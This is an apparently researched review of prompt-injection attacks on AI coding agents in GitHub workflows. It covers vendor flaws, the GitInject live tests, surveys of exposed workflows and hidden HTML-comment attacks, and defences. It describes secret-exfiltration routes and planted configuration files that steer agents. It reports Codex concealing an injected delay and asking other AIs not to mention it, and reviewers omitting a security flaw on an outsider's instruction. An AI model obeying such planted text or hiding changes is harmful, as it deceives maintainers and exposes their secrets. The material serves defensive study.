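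In Gemini CLI, Meged bypassed the limits on shell commands and the protections meant to hide secrets from those commands. Google gave this the maximum severity of 10 and changed how the program decides what to trust when nobody is there to approve its actions, accepting that this would break existing setups. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* lists Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and the accompanying GitHub action before 0.1.22 as affected, and notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Meged disclosed the flaws.

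Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the previous one. The first let an attack past a filter with 23 checks, because the filter accepted as harmless text something that the receiving program did not treat as text. Anthropic then removed the agent's shell. Meged next extracted secrets through commands for reading data, which the agent could run without approval, and finally through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

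Download counters are another outgoing channel, besides comments and commits. A download brings data in, but it also changes a number that anyone can see. An agent may therefore be able to transmit a secret without write permission, provided that its firewall lets it reach a site that publishes such numbers.

These results also qualify the advice to remove a triage agent's shell, since doing so does not protect secrets the agent can read by other means. With the flaw Microsoft found in Claude Code Action, for example, an attacker might steer the agent's file-reading tool towards sensitive files on the machine running the job.

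Witts writes that the vendors have patched all the flaws, while Underhill warns that organisations with similar configurations may still be exposed. Both are probably right. OpenAI, for example, fixed its own workflow, but any other project that runs two agents in one folder has to make the same change itself.

### Whether patches can solve the problem

Several of these flaws were ordinary programming errors that the vendors could correct with targeted fixes. The exception for GitHub Apps would have been a mistake in any privileged tool. Tenable (2026), a security company, reported another such error in February. When a trusted user started Claude Code Action on a pull request, the action loaded settings from the proposed branch, and those settings could run an attacker's program without approval. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.78. A long list of such fixes does not by itself prove that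 the design is wrong, since web browsers have also needed many security patches and people still use them to open pages written by strangers.

However, browser makers commit to protecting users from hostile pages, whereas Anthropic told Guan that its review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Maintainers must therefore keep hostile text away from the action, which is hard because its job is to read proposed changes. The Register, in an article reproduced by ThreatCluster, complains that AI vendors tend to call such flaws "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk".

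Guan also blames the design, but he draws a different lesson from it. He thinks the mistake is to put a shell and valuable secrets in the same place as titles and issues. He does not consider the injection itself a bug, because they are legitimate input that an agent has to process. Anthropic's response to his report supports him, because it blocked a single command and he knew of another that would do the same job. He recommends allowing only the few tools, secrets and network destinations that an agent needs. Meged's three rounds with Claude Code support the same conclusion. Rankiteo's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports his concern that paying researchers for each bypass may obscure the architectural problem.

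On its engineering blog, Anthropic takes a position closer to its critics', saying that it sets hard boundaries in the agent's environment through sandboxes, limits on file access and controls on outgoing connections. These boundaries do not rely on the model's judgement, but they have bugs of their own. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) describes two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, one of which let an attacker send any data inside the sandbox to any server. Anthropic patched both. Even a flawless sandbox would have allowed the leaks through GitHub if the agent held the secrets and had permission to post.

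The evidence therefore suggests that the recurring fault is in the design. Patches have blocked particular ways of attacking the agents and extracting secrets, and maintainers should install them. But how much an attacker can steal depends on which secrets the agent can reach, and blocking one more command does not change that. The fixes most likely to last seem to be those that changed the design, such as OpenAI's separate jobs.

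How a vendor classifies a flaw also affects who hears about it. Security tools often warn users by checking their software against CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. When *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported on Guan's study in April, none of the three vendors in the study had issued a CVE or a public advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* notes that this left people on older versions unaware of the risk. Many projects pin an action to one version so that nobody can slip altered code into it, and these projects don't get a fix until a maintainer learns of a reason to update. The flaws that Meged found in Claude Code and Gemini CLI did receive CVEs.

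## GitInject: attacks and defences tested in live workflows

Jafar Isbarov and colleagues at Virginia Tech and the AI Sequrity Company released *GitInject* in June 2026 and later revised it. The paper compares models and measures the drawbacks of defences for a project, both on a small scale. Guan, RyotaK and Meged had little reason to do either, because they were looking for flaws. *GitInject* covers agents that start when an outsider contributes something, without a maintainer first approving the run.

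### How the experiment works

Each run begins with a new public GitHub repository. The GitInject software adds a workflow, some source files and the secrets the workflow needs, then opens a pull request or an issue containing the attacker's text. GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any other project. When the job ends, the software records the outcome and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues owned all the repositories and paid for the model calls.

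GitInject tested eleven attacks on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suits every workflow, so there were 23 combinations, each run five times with every model tested on it. The workflows came from the vendors' published examples and were unchanged except for Google's, which was switched to the `pull_request_target` trigger so that it would have access to its secrets.

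Most successful attacks leave a trace that ordinary software can find, such as a token in a public comment. The researchers looked for these traces in GitHub's own records, a check that injected text cannot influence. They could not do this for manipulated reviews, where the attacker wants the agent to leave something out. For these reviews, another model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged each one against written criteria, and the researchers checked every verdict they report.

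Fifteen of the 23 combinations worked on at least one model, and every vendor's agent was open to at least one serious attack. Of the fifteen, seven used configuration files and four only ran up the project's bill for the model. The evidence for another three comes only from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. In one of those three, a stranger's issue got Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. The last was a manipulated review that worked on two of the smaller Gemini models.

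### What simulators leave out

Researchers often test prompt injection in simulators, which intercept the model's tool calls and return made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues ran three simulators on 69 attacks that they had also tested live on GitHub, where 14 succeeded and 55 failed. AgentDojo, the best of the three, classified 10 of the 14 successful attacks (71.4%) as safe. It also predicted that 8 of the 55 failed attacks would succeed.

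The other two, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14 that succeeded. Overall accuracy means very little here because most attacks did fail. These two matched the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo.

AgentDojo misses attacks because its simulator lacks the token that a real GitHub job has. GitHub's standard step for fetching code leaves this token on the machine, where the agent's commands can read it. If an injection tells the agent to look for the token, the agent finds a working credential on GitHub but nothing in the simulator, which reports that the attack failed. False alarms occur when a real sandbox blocks something that the simulator allows.

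The 71.4% figure shouldn't count against simulators in general, because six of the ten tasks in the comparison depend on things that exist only on a real GitHub machine. The designers of the three simulators never meant to reproduce those things, and Isbarov and colleagues say that a simulator with a more realistic machine would do better. But the comparison does show that a maintainer can learn little from a vendor's good simulator score about whether a particular workflow will leak its token.

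Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, one of which was to hide an instruction in the error message of a failing test. An agent that repairs failing tests would read the message and attach the project's release label to code that nobody had reviewed. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it checks for a piece of information that GitHub leaves out for forks.

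### Instructions from a file that nobody has merged

The most important result concerns configuration files. An outsider forks the project, adds a file named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, and opens a pull request. To let the agent review the change, the workflow fetches the project as it would look after the merge, including the outsider's file, into the working folder. The harness loads that file as the project's own instructions before the agent starts the review, even though nobody has accepted the change.

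Isbarov and colleagues used such files to steal credentials and to hide a security flaw from the reviewing agent. They also put instructions with similar aims in pull request and issue text. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each model worked, excluding the attack meant to run up the project's bill.

| Model | Pull-request or issue text | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
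| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in pull-request and issue text, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted those in configuration files.

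The difference might have come from the wording of the attacks, so the researchers ran paired tests. They gave the same model the same instruction in the same workflow, once in the pull request's text and once in a configuration file. There were 14 such pairs across the seven models that had followed instructions in the files. In ten pairs the instruction worked only in the file, and in the other four it worked in both places.

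The effect was clearest in the theft of the Gemini API key. Google's program removes the key from the environment of any command the agent runs, but keeps it in its own memory, where a command can still find it. An instruction to fetch the key from memory failed in all five runs with each of the three Gemini models when it came in the pull request, but worked in all five runs with each model when it came in GEMINI.md.

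*GitInject* presents this as a structural fault, since a model cannot tell whether a configuration file came from an outsider or the owner once the harness loads both kinds in the same way. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still resisted, perhaps because a model can also judge an instruction by its content, and a request to publish a token is suspicious whoever wrote it. Isbarov and colleagues accept that both the harness and the model matter, but they warn against waiting for better models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini they tested, obeyed both files.

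The results did not depend on exact wording, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model rewrote two of the attacks in ten ways each. All the rewritten versions worked in CLAUDE.md, and none worked in the pull request's text. Both attacks also worked through CLAUDE.md in Claude Code workflows that the researchers wrote for GitLab and Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, the credential theft also worked from the pull request's text in all five runs. The researchers suspect that the agent there does not separate the pull request's text from its operator's instructions, but they did not test this.

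### Who is exposed

*GitInject* reports that GitHub's code search found about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Claude Code Action in September 2026. Far fewer projects are probably vulnerable to these attacks from a stranger. Isbarov and colleagues ran the Claude and Codex reviewers on the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, so a job started by a pull request from a fork would lack the key it needs to call the model. By default, Claude Code Action also wouldn't run for a stranger.

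A stranger could therefore probably use the attacks only on projects whose maintainers have relaxed these protections. Maintainers who want automatic reviews of strangers' contributions have to relax them, so the tests match a real kind of project.

Anthropic has also changed how its action treats files from a pull request. OSV's *CVE 2026 47751* records a flaw similar to the one Tenable reported, but in a settings file for outside tools. Since version 1.0.74, the action replaces that file and Claude's settings folder with the versions from the project's own branch before the agent starts.

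It is less clear how well this covers CLAUDE.md. In April, the developer mahangu (2026) proposed *fix*, a change to the action's code, because copies of CLAUDE.md in subfolders were missing from the list of replaced files. The list quoted in the proposal already includes the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. If it is accurate, current versions should block the simplest form of the attack. However, Isbarov and colleagues report that this form succeeded, though they note that any of their results may have changed since they informed the vendors. A maintainer would have to test the version in use to be sure.

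### Manipulated reviews

In one attack on a reviewer, the researchers prepared a pull request for Flask, a Python web framework. It added a module meant to protect web forms against forged requests. The module takes slightly longer to compare two secret values when more characters match, so an attacker can gradually work out the secret by timing the comparison. The researchers included a code comment falsely claiming that the comparison avoids this problem.

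Without a CLAUDE.md file, Claude identified the flaw. The researchers then added one that excluded such comparisons from the review. With this file in place, Claude wrote that the code handled the comparisons appropriately, and it reported only problems unrelated to security.

Restricting the agent's tools does not help against this, because the agent only reads the code and posts a comment, as every reviewing agent must, but leaves one problem out. It runs no command that a filter could block and sends no secret that a firewall could stop. Inspecting the review with other software is just as difficult, because a favourable review of bad code looks much like a favourable review of good code.

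The harm depends on how much the project relies on the agent's review. If the project merges whatever the agent approves, the outsider has in effect committed code, even though the agent may not have permission to change files. If a maintainer reads every change, the agent's review is only a second opinion, and the maintainer can see the suspicious CLAUDE.md among the changed files. Many projects are probably in between, since a busy maintainer may read code less closely after a clean security review. A reviewing agent's effective permissions therefore depend partly on how people and other workflows use its verdict, which no settings file records.

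A model that resists this attack may also disregard maintainers' own rules. Maintainers sometimes specify what a reviewer should ignore, and a model that reports a flaw despite an outsider's rule would presumably do the same despite theirs. For security flaws, that seems better than missing a flaw because the model followed an outsider's rule.

### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or spotting outdated documentation, to measure how much the defences interfered with normal work.

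| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Do not keep the job's token after fetching the code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the attack on the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four manipulated reviews, the attack on the bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks in the pull request's text, the attack on the bill |
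| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, although the agent can no longer merge |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A manipulated review, the attack on the bill |
| The same three, for trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |

The token measure is the easiest to recommend. It adds one line to the workflow, `persist-credentials: false`, which stops GitHub's standard checkout step from leaving the token stored in the job. It stopped three attacks without breaking any of the ordinary tasks, and it is also useful in workflows without an agent. It does not protect API keys, which reach the job by another route.

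Restricting the tools stopped every theft, including that of the Gemini key, because each one needed a shell command. It also blocked one ordinary task that required a shell. Isbarov and colleagues say that they blocked the commands they tested, not every possible way to reach a credential. Meged's work supports that caution, since he extracted secrets from Claude Code after Anthropic had removed the shell.

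Removing Markdown files works because all three configuration files end in `.md`. It stopped all six attacks that used them, including the manipulated reviews that tool restriction had let through. However, it also hides every legitimate documentation change from the reviewer, and it covers only the formats tested. Gemini's program also loads custom commands from another type of file, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript, but the researchers did not test whether outsiders could use these.

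A better version of the same idea would replace every file that the harness treats as configuration with the copy from the main branch, as Anthropic's action now does for some of them. The reviewer would still see ordinary documentation. Maintainers would still need a complete list of configuration files, but the vendor controls that list, and it grew during the study. A workflow can instead fetch the trusted branch into the working folder and put the outsider's version in a separate folder, to be read only as data. This avoids the need for a list, provided that the harness does not also load configuration from the second folder.

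The author filter is more restrictive than its score of 4 out of 5 suggests. It stopped all nine attacks because they came from outsiders, whose work it excludes from review entirely. A project that receives most of its pull requests from outsiders would lose most of the agent's reviews. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the maintainer approves, the agent is exposed to the same attacks as before.

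Advisory-only permissions come out worst in the table, partly because of how the researchers defined success. They counted an attack on a review as successful if the agent failed to mention the flaw, whether or not anyone merged the code, so taking away the agent's power to merge cannot change that score. Doing so does guarantee that somebody else makes the final decision, which may well justify losing one ordinary task in five, but it is no reason to trust the review itself more.

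For projects that want automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests, Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the token, tool and Markdown measures. This seems right, and the two attacks that remain are less worrying than the others. Manipulating the review through the pull request's text worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so a stronger model might prevent it. The other attack increases the bill by submitting a pull request with the longest text GitHub accepts. With Claude Opus 4.7, it cost the researchers $1.11 per pull request when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred such pull requests would be an expensive nuisance, and limiting the input length would reduce the cost.

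### How far the results reach

On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs with a given model or failed in all five. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals in *GitInject* are wide. An attack that failed five times might still work in up to 43.4% of attempts, and one that worked five times might work in as few as 56.6%. Even a low success rate matters, because an outsider can keep trying. An attack that works one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, but someone who tried it ten times would have an almost 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

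The scores for ordinary work are based on five tasks, so each task accounts for 20 percentage points. The list of attacks is also incomplete, and a failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not work. The defence table is therefore probably more useful for seeing which defence stops which kind of attack than for its exact fractions.

Models released since the tests generally resist injection better. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks offline against five models, including Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5. Even with the HTML comments left in, four of the five never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model, did so in about one case in five. Nakibly and Babo point out that projects naturally choose such models for agents that run on every new issue. However, their replay used simulated tools, and GitInject's comparison gives reason for caution about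 results obtained that way.

Later work also supports the finding that where an instruction is placed matters, apart from its wording. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) kept the text of an attack on GPT-4o fixed and moved it from a random place to one the researchers had predicted would be effective. The success rate rose from 38.8% to 77.1% in one set of tests and from 25.6% to 34.7% in another. Agents with GPT-5.6 and Claude models were almost immune to a standard attack, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was noticeably more susceptible, which fits its results in GitInject. *CARI* delivered identical text in three working contexts, 15 times each, and also found large differences between contexts for GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

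An attack's success can also depend on what the developer asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories that contained hostile instructions. Agents asked to run the tests carried out the attack most often and warned the user least often. This held for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Claude Code with Sonnet was the most resistant throughout. Running tests is among the most routine requests developers make, so a project can hardly avoid the risk by avoiding unusual requests.

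### Configuration files that arrive by other routes

In GitInject, the hostile file arrives with the pull request, so the workflow has a chance to remove it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a file that appears while the agent is working. NVIDIA's security testers built a small Go program that depended on a library they had made malicious. A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library ran, detected that it was in a Codex environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project.

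Codex followed the new file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. The file also contained instructions to ignore the developer's request and to leave the delay out of the pull request description. Codex also added a code comment in which it asked any AI summarising the change not to mention the delay. Neither an author filter nor a cleaning step before the agent starts would have caught the file, because it had never been part of a pull request or a commit.

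OpenAI replied that this does not significantly increase the risk that a malicious dependency already poses. The reply is reasonable for a library that ships with the finished program, because the library can delay that program without an agent's help. NVIDIA also acknowledges that the attacker must already be able to run code. The reply is less convincing for dependencies used only during development, such as testing tools. Their code normally stays out of the finished program, but an agent they influence could write a change that users eventually receive.

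NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions, protecting AGENTS.md against modification and watching for unexpected changes to files. Pinning keeps out a library that turns malicious in a later release, but not one that was already malicious when the project adopted it. Protecting AGENTS.md addresses the attack more directly, because it would leave the library no trusted place to put its instructions. The protection would also have to prevent the library from creating new configuration files.

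Hostile instructions can also be in files that the maintainers have already accepted. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a demonstration by the academic ASSET Research Group in which a merged AGENTS.md file led a coding agent to hidden instructions during a later task. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) likewise committed its test attacks to the repository's history. It compared injections in configuration files with those in READMEs and source files, and found that the location affects how often an attack succeeds.

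Once a hostile agent configuration file is in the main branch, measures that depend on who opened the current pull request cannot help, and restoring configuration from that branch would bring the hostile file back. Maintainers have the best chance of stopping it before the merge. They should therefore review changes to an agent's configuration as carefully as changes to a workflow file, and should not leave that review to an agent that loads the file it is reviewing.

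## Two surveys of public GitHub repositories

Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they owned, so their results don't show how many real projects have the same weaknesses or how often anyone tries to exploit them. Two surveys of public repositories give some idea of both. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues counted workflows that pass a stranger's text to a language model without adequate protection. In November, Nakibly and Babo counted hidden messages to AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments.

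### Who can start the model

Maintainers usually assemble a workflow from actions, ready-made steps that one project publishes and others reuse. Wang and colleagues collected 1,033 actions published as AI-assisted and used a language model to extract their security settings from the documentation. They checked 100 of the resulting records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Only 21 actions had an explicit control over who could start them.

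That figure overstates the problem, because 301 of the actions did not use a language model and most of the others appear in few projects. Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action, which both have such a control, account for roughly two fifths of the survey's 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. But the control helps only if maintainers leave it on. The Codex labelling workflow, for example, lets any GitHub user start the agent.

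### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

Wang and colleagues wrote an analyser called TaintAWI to find vulnerable workflows. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it wherever the program copies it, to see whether it reaches a place where it could do harm. The analyser reads the workflow files without running them.

In the Codex workflow, the analyser first marks the issue's title and body as tainted, since anyone can open an issue. It then builds a graph of the workflow, showing which values flow into which others and which jobs wait for which. The title and body lead to the agent's prompt in this graph, and the agent has tools, so the analyser records a Prompt-to-Agent path.

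An ordinary taint analyser would stop there, because no line of the workflow copies the title into the agent's answer. TaintAWI treats an answer as possibly tainted if the model has read tainted text. It therefore follows the answer from the first job into the second, where a script takes the labels from it and applies them to the issue. The script changes something on GitHub, so the analyser also records a Prompt-to-Script path.

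Finally, it looks for a guard that would keep a stranger from starting the job, such as a list of permitted users in the action's settings or a condition in the workflow file. A list that admits everyone doesn't count. An instruction in the prompt to ignore injections doesn't count either, because the model reads it along with the attack.

Before this last check, the analyser had found a path in 881 workflows. Guards blocked the path in 362 of them. The guard was a feature of the action in 335 of those, and maintainers had written one into the workflow in only 56 (29 had both). Evidently, maintainers rarely add their own protection, so the action's default settings matter a great deal. The figures for individual actions are consistent with this.

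| Action | Controls who can start it | Workflows in the survey | Confirmed vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code base action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The controls probably explain only part of the difference between 0.2% and 49.4%, because projects use these actions for different tasks and many of the vulnerable `ai-inference` workflows are copies of one template. But the difference is large, and it supports Wang and colleagues' advice that every such action should block strangers unless a maintainer allows them. GitHub follows this rule for Copilot's automations, which by default ignore events from people without write access.

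### What "confirmed exploitable" means

The analyser reported the remaining 519 workflows as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues reviewed all of them by hand, rejected 23 and called the other 496 "confirmed exploitable". These make up 3.7% of the workflows and belong to 440 repositories. Other people had already reported 153 of them, but the maintainers had not fixed those. The other 343 were new.

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can open issues, comment and send pull requests but cannot change the workflow, the project's settings or its secrets. They counted a case as confirmed if a person who read the workflow agreed that this attacker's text could reach the prompt or the later script and that no guard would block it. They did not attack the workflows to confirm cases, so a confirmed case leaves open whether the model would obey the text. In the live tests of *GitInject*, six of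 nine models resisted every attack in issue and pull-request text.

Some of the 496 were probably not worth attacking. Of the 343 new cases, 156 were in repositories with no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and involved workflows that had never run successfully. Wang and colleagues gave the other 187 priority for disclosure.

Wang and colleagues found that 102 of the 187 were in repositories with no private way to report a flaw, so they first asked those maintainers to provide one. They sent formal reports about the other 85. By publication, they had received 26 responses. In 24 cases, the maintainers had accepted the report or fixed the workflow, and OpenAI and Google had acknowledged the other two. These responses suggest that the people best placed to judge the flaws consider them real, although maintainers who disagreed may not have answered.

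The survey also misses some exposed workflows. Wang and colleagues examined 400 alerts that other scanners had raised but TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. TaintAWI traces text from the fields that GitHub supplies when an event starts a workflow, such as an issue's title, so it would not detect a hostile configuration file in a pull request. It would presumably also miss an agent that receives only an issue's number and fetches the text with its own tools.

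Wang and colleagues recommend that last arrangement, provided that the agent can fetch the issue only with restricted commands. It keeps the stranger's text out of the maintainer's instructions, which may help the model tell them apart. But the agent still reads the same text, so adopting the arrangement may remove the analyser's warning without removing much of the risk. The restriction on commands probably provides most of the protection.

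### Injection through a model's answer

The largest group of vulnerable workflows, 393 of the 496 cases, contained no agent. They used GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends one prompt to a model and returns the text of its answer. The model has no tools and can't act itself, but the workflows are vulnerable because of what an ordinary script does with the answer. Prompt-to-Script paths appear in 419 of the 496 cases, Prompt-to-Agent paths appear in 103, and 26 cases have both.

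One of the sample workflows that GitHub publishes for projects to copy asked a model to summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. The workflow inserted the summary into a shell command before the shell interpreted it, so the shell could run parts of a suitably worded summary as commands. A stranger who could influence the summary might therefore run code in a job that held a token for the project, even though the maintainers had not given the model a shell.

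GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but projects that had already copied it kept the old version. Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used it. A fix to an action can reach every project that follows the action's latest version, but a copied template has to be corrected separately in each project.

Google's sample workflow for sorting issues gave the model a batch of issues, and the model returned a list of issue numbers with labels for each. The script checked that the labels were valid but not that the issues belonged to the batch, so a hostile issue could make the project's bot relabel another issue or pull request. More than 100 projects had adopted this workflow or a close variant before Google changed it. A fixed list of labels limits the harm from a misled model, but a script has to check every field of the answer, including the issue number.

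Most of the exposed jobs did work that maintainers tend to regard as harmless. In 391 cases the attacker could influence a change made through GitHub's interface, such as a label, a comment or an edit to an issue. Only 81 cases involved writing files, which does not in itself commit them, but 307 involved running shell commands or tools. A project that isolated only agents with permission to commit would leave most of these workflows unchanged, including many where the main danger is the script that runs afterwards.

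Wang and colleagues ran four conventional scanners on the same workflows, and none found more than 78 of the 496 cases. The comparison favours TaintAWI, because the 496 cases came from its own reports. Even so, none of the four scanners found any Prompt-to-Script cases, because they do not follow data through a model's answer.

### Searching for hidden instructions

Nakibly and Babo looked for signs that people on GitHub write to AI agents in ways that human readers don't see. They searched about 142.7 million items. About 95 million were all the public issues and pull requests opened between June and September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, which let them look back to August 2025 and include comments. They also searched the README files of the two million most-starred repositories.

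The first search was for phrases typical of injection attacks. In one month of data it produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. The next search was for concealed text, which in issues, pull requests and comments means HTML comments. This search does not depend on the text's wording or language.

| Step | Items left |
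|---|---|
| Search all issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with hidden text, ignoring known bots | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model flags anything that may address an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model reviews the flagged items | 13,141 |
| Remove items whose hidden text comes only from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Review every remaining item by hand | 2,281 |

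The template step is necessary because many projects supply a form for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the form into each new item, so the guidance looks like text the contributor hid. Without this step, Nakibly and Babo would have wrongly attributed 7,890 texts to contributors.

The manual review mattered even more for attacks, because the stronger model's labels alone would have overstated their number more than twentyfold. Before the review began, the model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. The review found another 11 attacks among items the model had given a milder label.

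### What the hidden text asks for

Of the 2,281 findings, 1,519 are notes that projects leave for their own agents. Another 374 steer what an agent writes, usually for convenience, and 43 of these ask an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. Another 345 are defensive, such as a line in a pull request form that tells agents not to touch the section meant for human testers. Only 43 findings are attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as text meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests.

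That is about one attack per 3.3 million items. The attacker wanted secrets in 19 of the 43 attacks, a favour from the agent in 16, and a false verdict in 8, such as that an issue had passed a check. One account wrote 11 of the 16 requests for favours. It posted them in issues in its own repositories, asking any agent that came to fix the issue to star and follow its projects first.

The others were more purposeful. Twenty-four attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, 17 of them the one that sorted issues. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have taken from the workflow file. Nineteen were in repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Two of these, from April, targeted the Codex labelling agent that Wang and colleagues used as their example a month later.

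An issue in the Gemini CLI repository, for example, looked like an ordinary crash report but contained hidden text addressed to the project's duplicate-finding agent. The text claimed that the agent was in a maintenance mode and asked it to put the job's token where a later step might publish it. A maintainer who looked at the issue before approving the agent's run would have seen nothing wrong.

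Some of the attackers may not have been criminals. Six attacks sent their results to services that security researchers often use to prove that an injection worked, and the typical attacker's account was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo count these six as attacks because such a service can receive a real secret. They excluded harmless tests that were openly labeled as tests.

Attacks tend to stay online. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 still contained their hidden text. Only one targeted project had removed an attack. Some had closed the issue, but agents can still read the text in a closed issue.

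### Stripping hidden text

In Nakibly and Babo's offline replay, only the small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out any of the 43 attacks. It carried out 8 (19%), one of them only partially, and none after the HTML comments were removed.

Luna followed half of the attempts to get a false verdict, but only 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. One might expect this difference, because applying a label, unlike sending credentials to a stranger, is part of the agent's normal job. Projects that have taken away their agent's shell are still vulnerable to false verdicts, since the agent can apply a false label without one.

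The stronger models obeyed none of the 43 attacks, but each model faced each attack only once, and a model that obeyed one attack in twenty would still have an 11% chance of obeying none of the 43. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. These refusals stopped the attacks but left the issues unsorted, so an outsider could at least use such text to keep the agent from working. In a few cases the models refused even after the hidden text was gone.

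Stripping HTML comments removed every attack in the sample, which was almost guaranteed because Nakibly and Babo looked only for text in HTML comments. The result does show that the visible parts of these issues caused no trouble, but attackers could still switch to visible text.

Even so, it would be hard to justify leaving the comments in for an agent that has no use for them.

 

Stripping hidden text takes almost no compute and lets the maintainer and the agent read the same text. GitHub does this for its Copilot agent and also doesn't show the agent comments by people without write access. Guan's demonstration against Copilot relied on an HTML comment in an issue, so the filter either was added later or didn't cover that case.

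Stripping hidden text also disables messages that are not attacks, which made up 98% of the hidden messages in the survey. Nakibly and Babo therefore advise projects to remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep what the project's members and bots wrote. That rule is better for projects that use hidden notes, provided they can trust the notes.

### Markers that anyone can type

The notes that projects leave for their own agents are mostly short coded markers. In the aidevops project, several agents look for work in the same issues. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. If its claim came first, it starts work. Otherwise, it leaves the issue to the agent that claimed it first. The comment thread stores the claims where all the agents can read them, so the project doesn't need a separate database.

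The practice is spreading quickly. Nakibly and Babo found 1.9 such notes per million new issues and pull requests in June, and 10.1 in September. Almost half of the notes they found were in comments, and they had only a small sample of comments, so the real number must be much higher.

A marker is ordinary text that doesn't prove who wrote it. Anyone can see the format in the raw text of a public thread, and anyone who can comment can post a copy. If the agent or script that reads the marker checks only the format, it will treat the copy as genuine. A forged claim on an issue would be a nuisance, because it could keep the project's agents from ever starting work. But 47 markers in 10 projects recorded an approval, a change that was ready to merge or a check that someone had bypassed. Forging one of these could move an outsider's code closer to the main branch without the outsider having to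 manipulate a model.

The danger is plausible but unproven. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read these markers check who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest was an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository with a hidden note, written as if it came from the triage system, saying that the issue had already passed review. The issue's author had invented the note's format.

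GitHub records the author of every comment and their relationship to the project, so a program can accept markers only from trusted accounts. This easy fix would stop a stranger from posting a marker directly, but not from getting one of the project's own agents to post it. An agent that sorts issues usually comments from the project's bot account, so a forged marker it posted would come from a trusted author. An attacker with a stolen token might also be able to edit a trusted account's text, as RyotaK found with issues.

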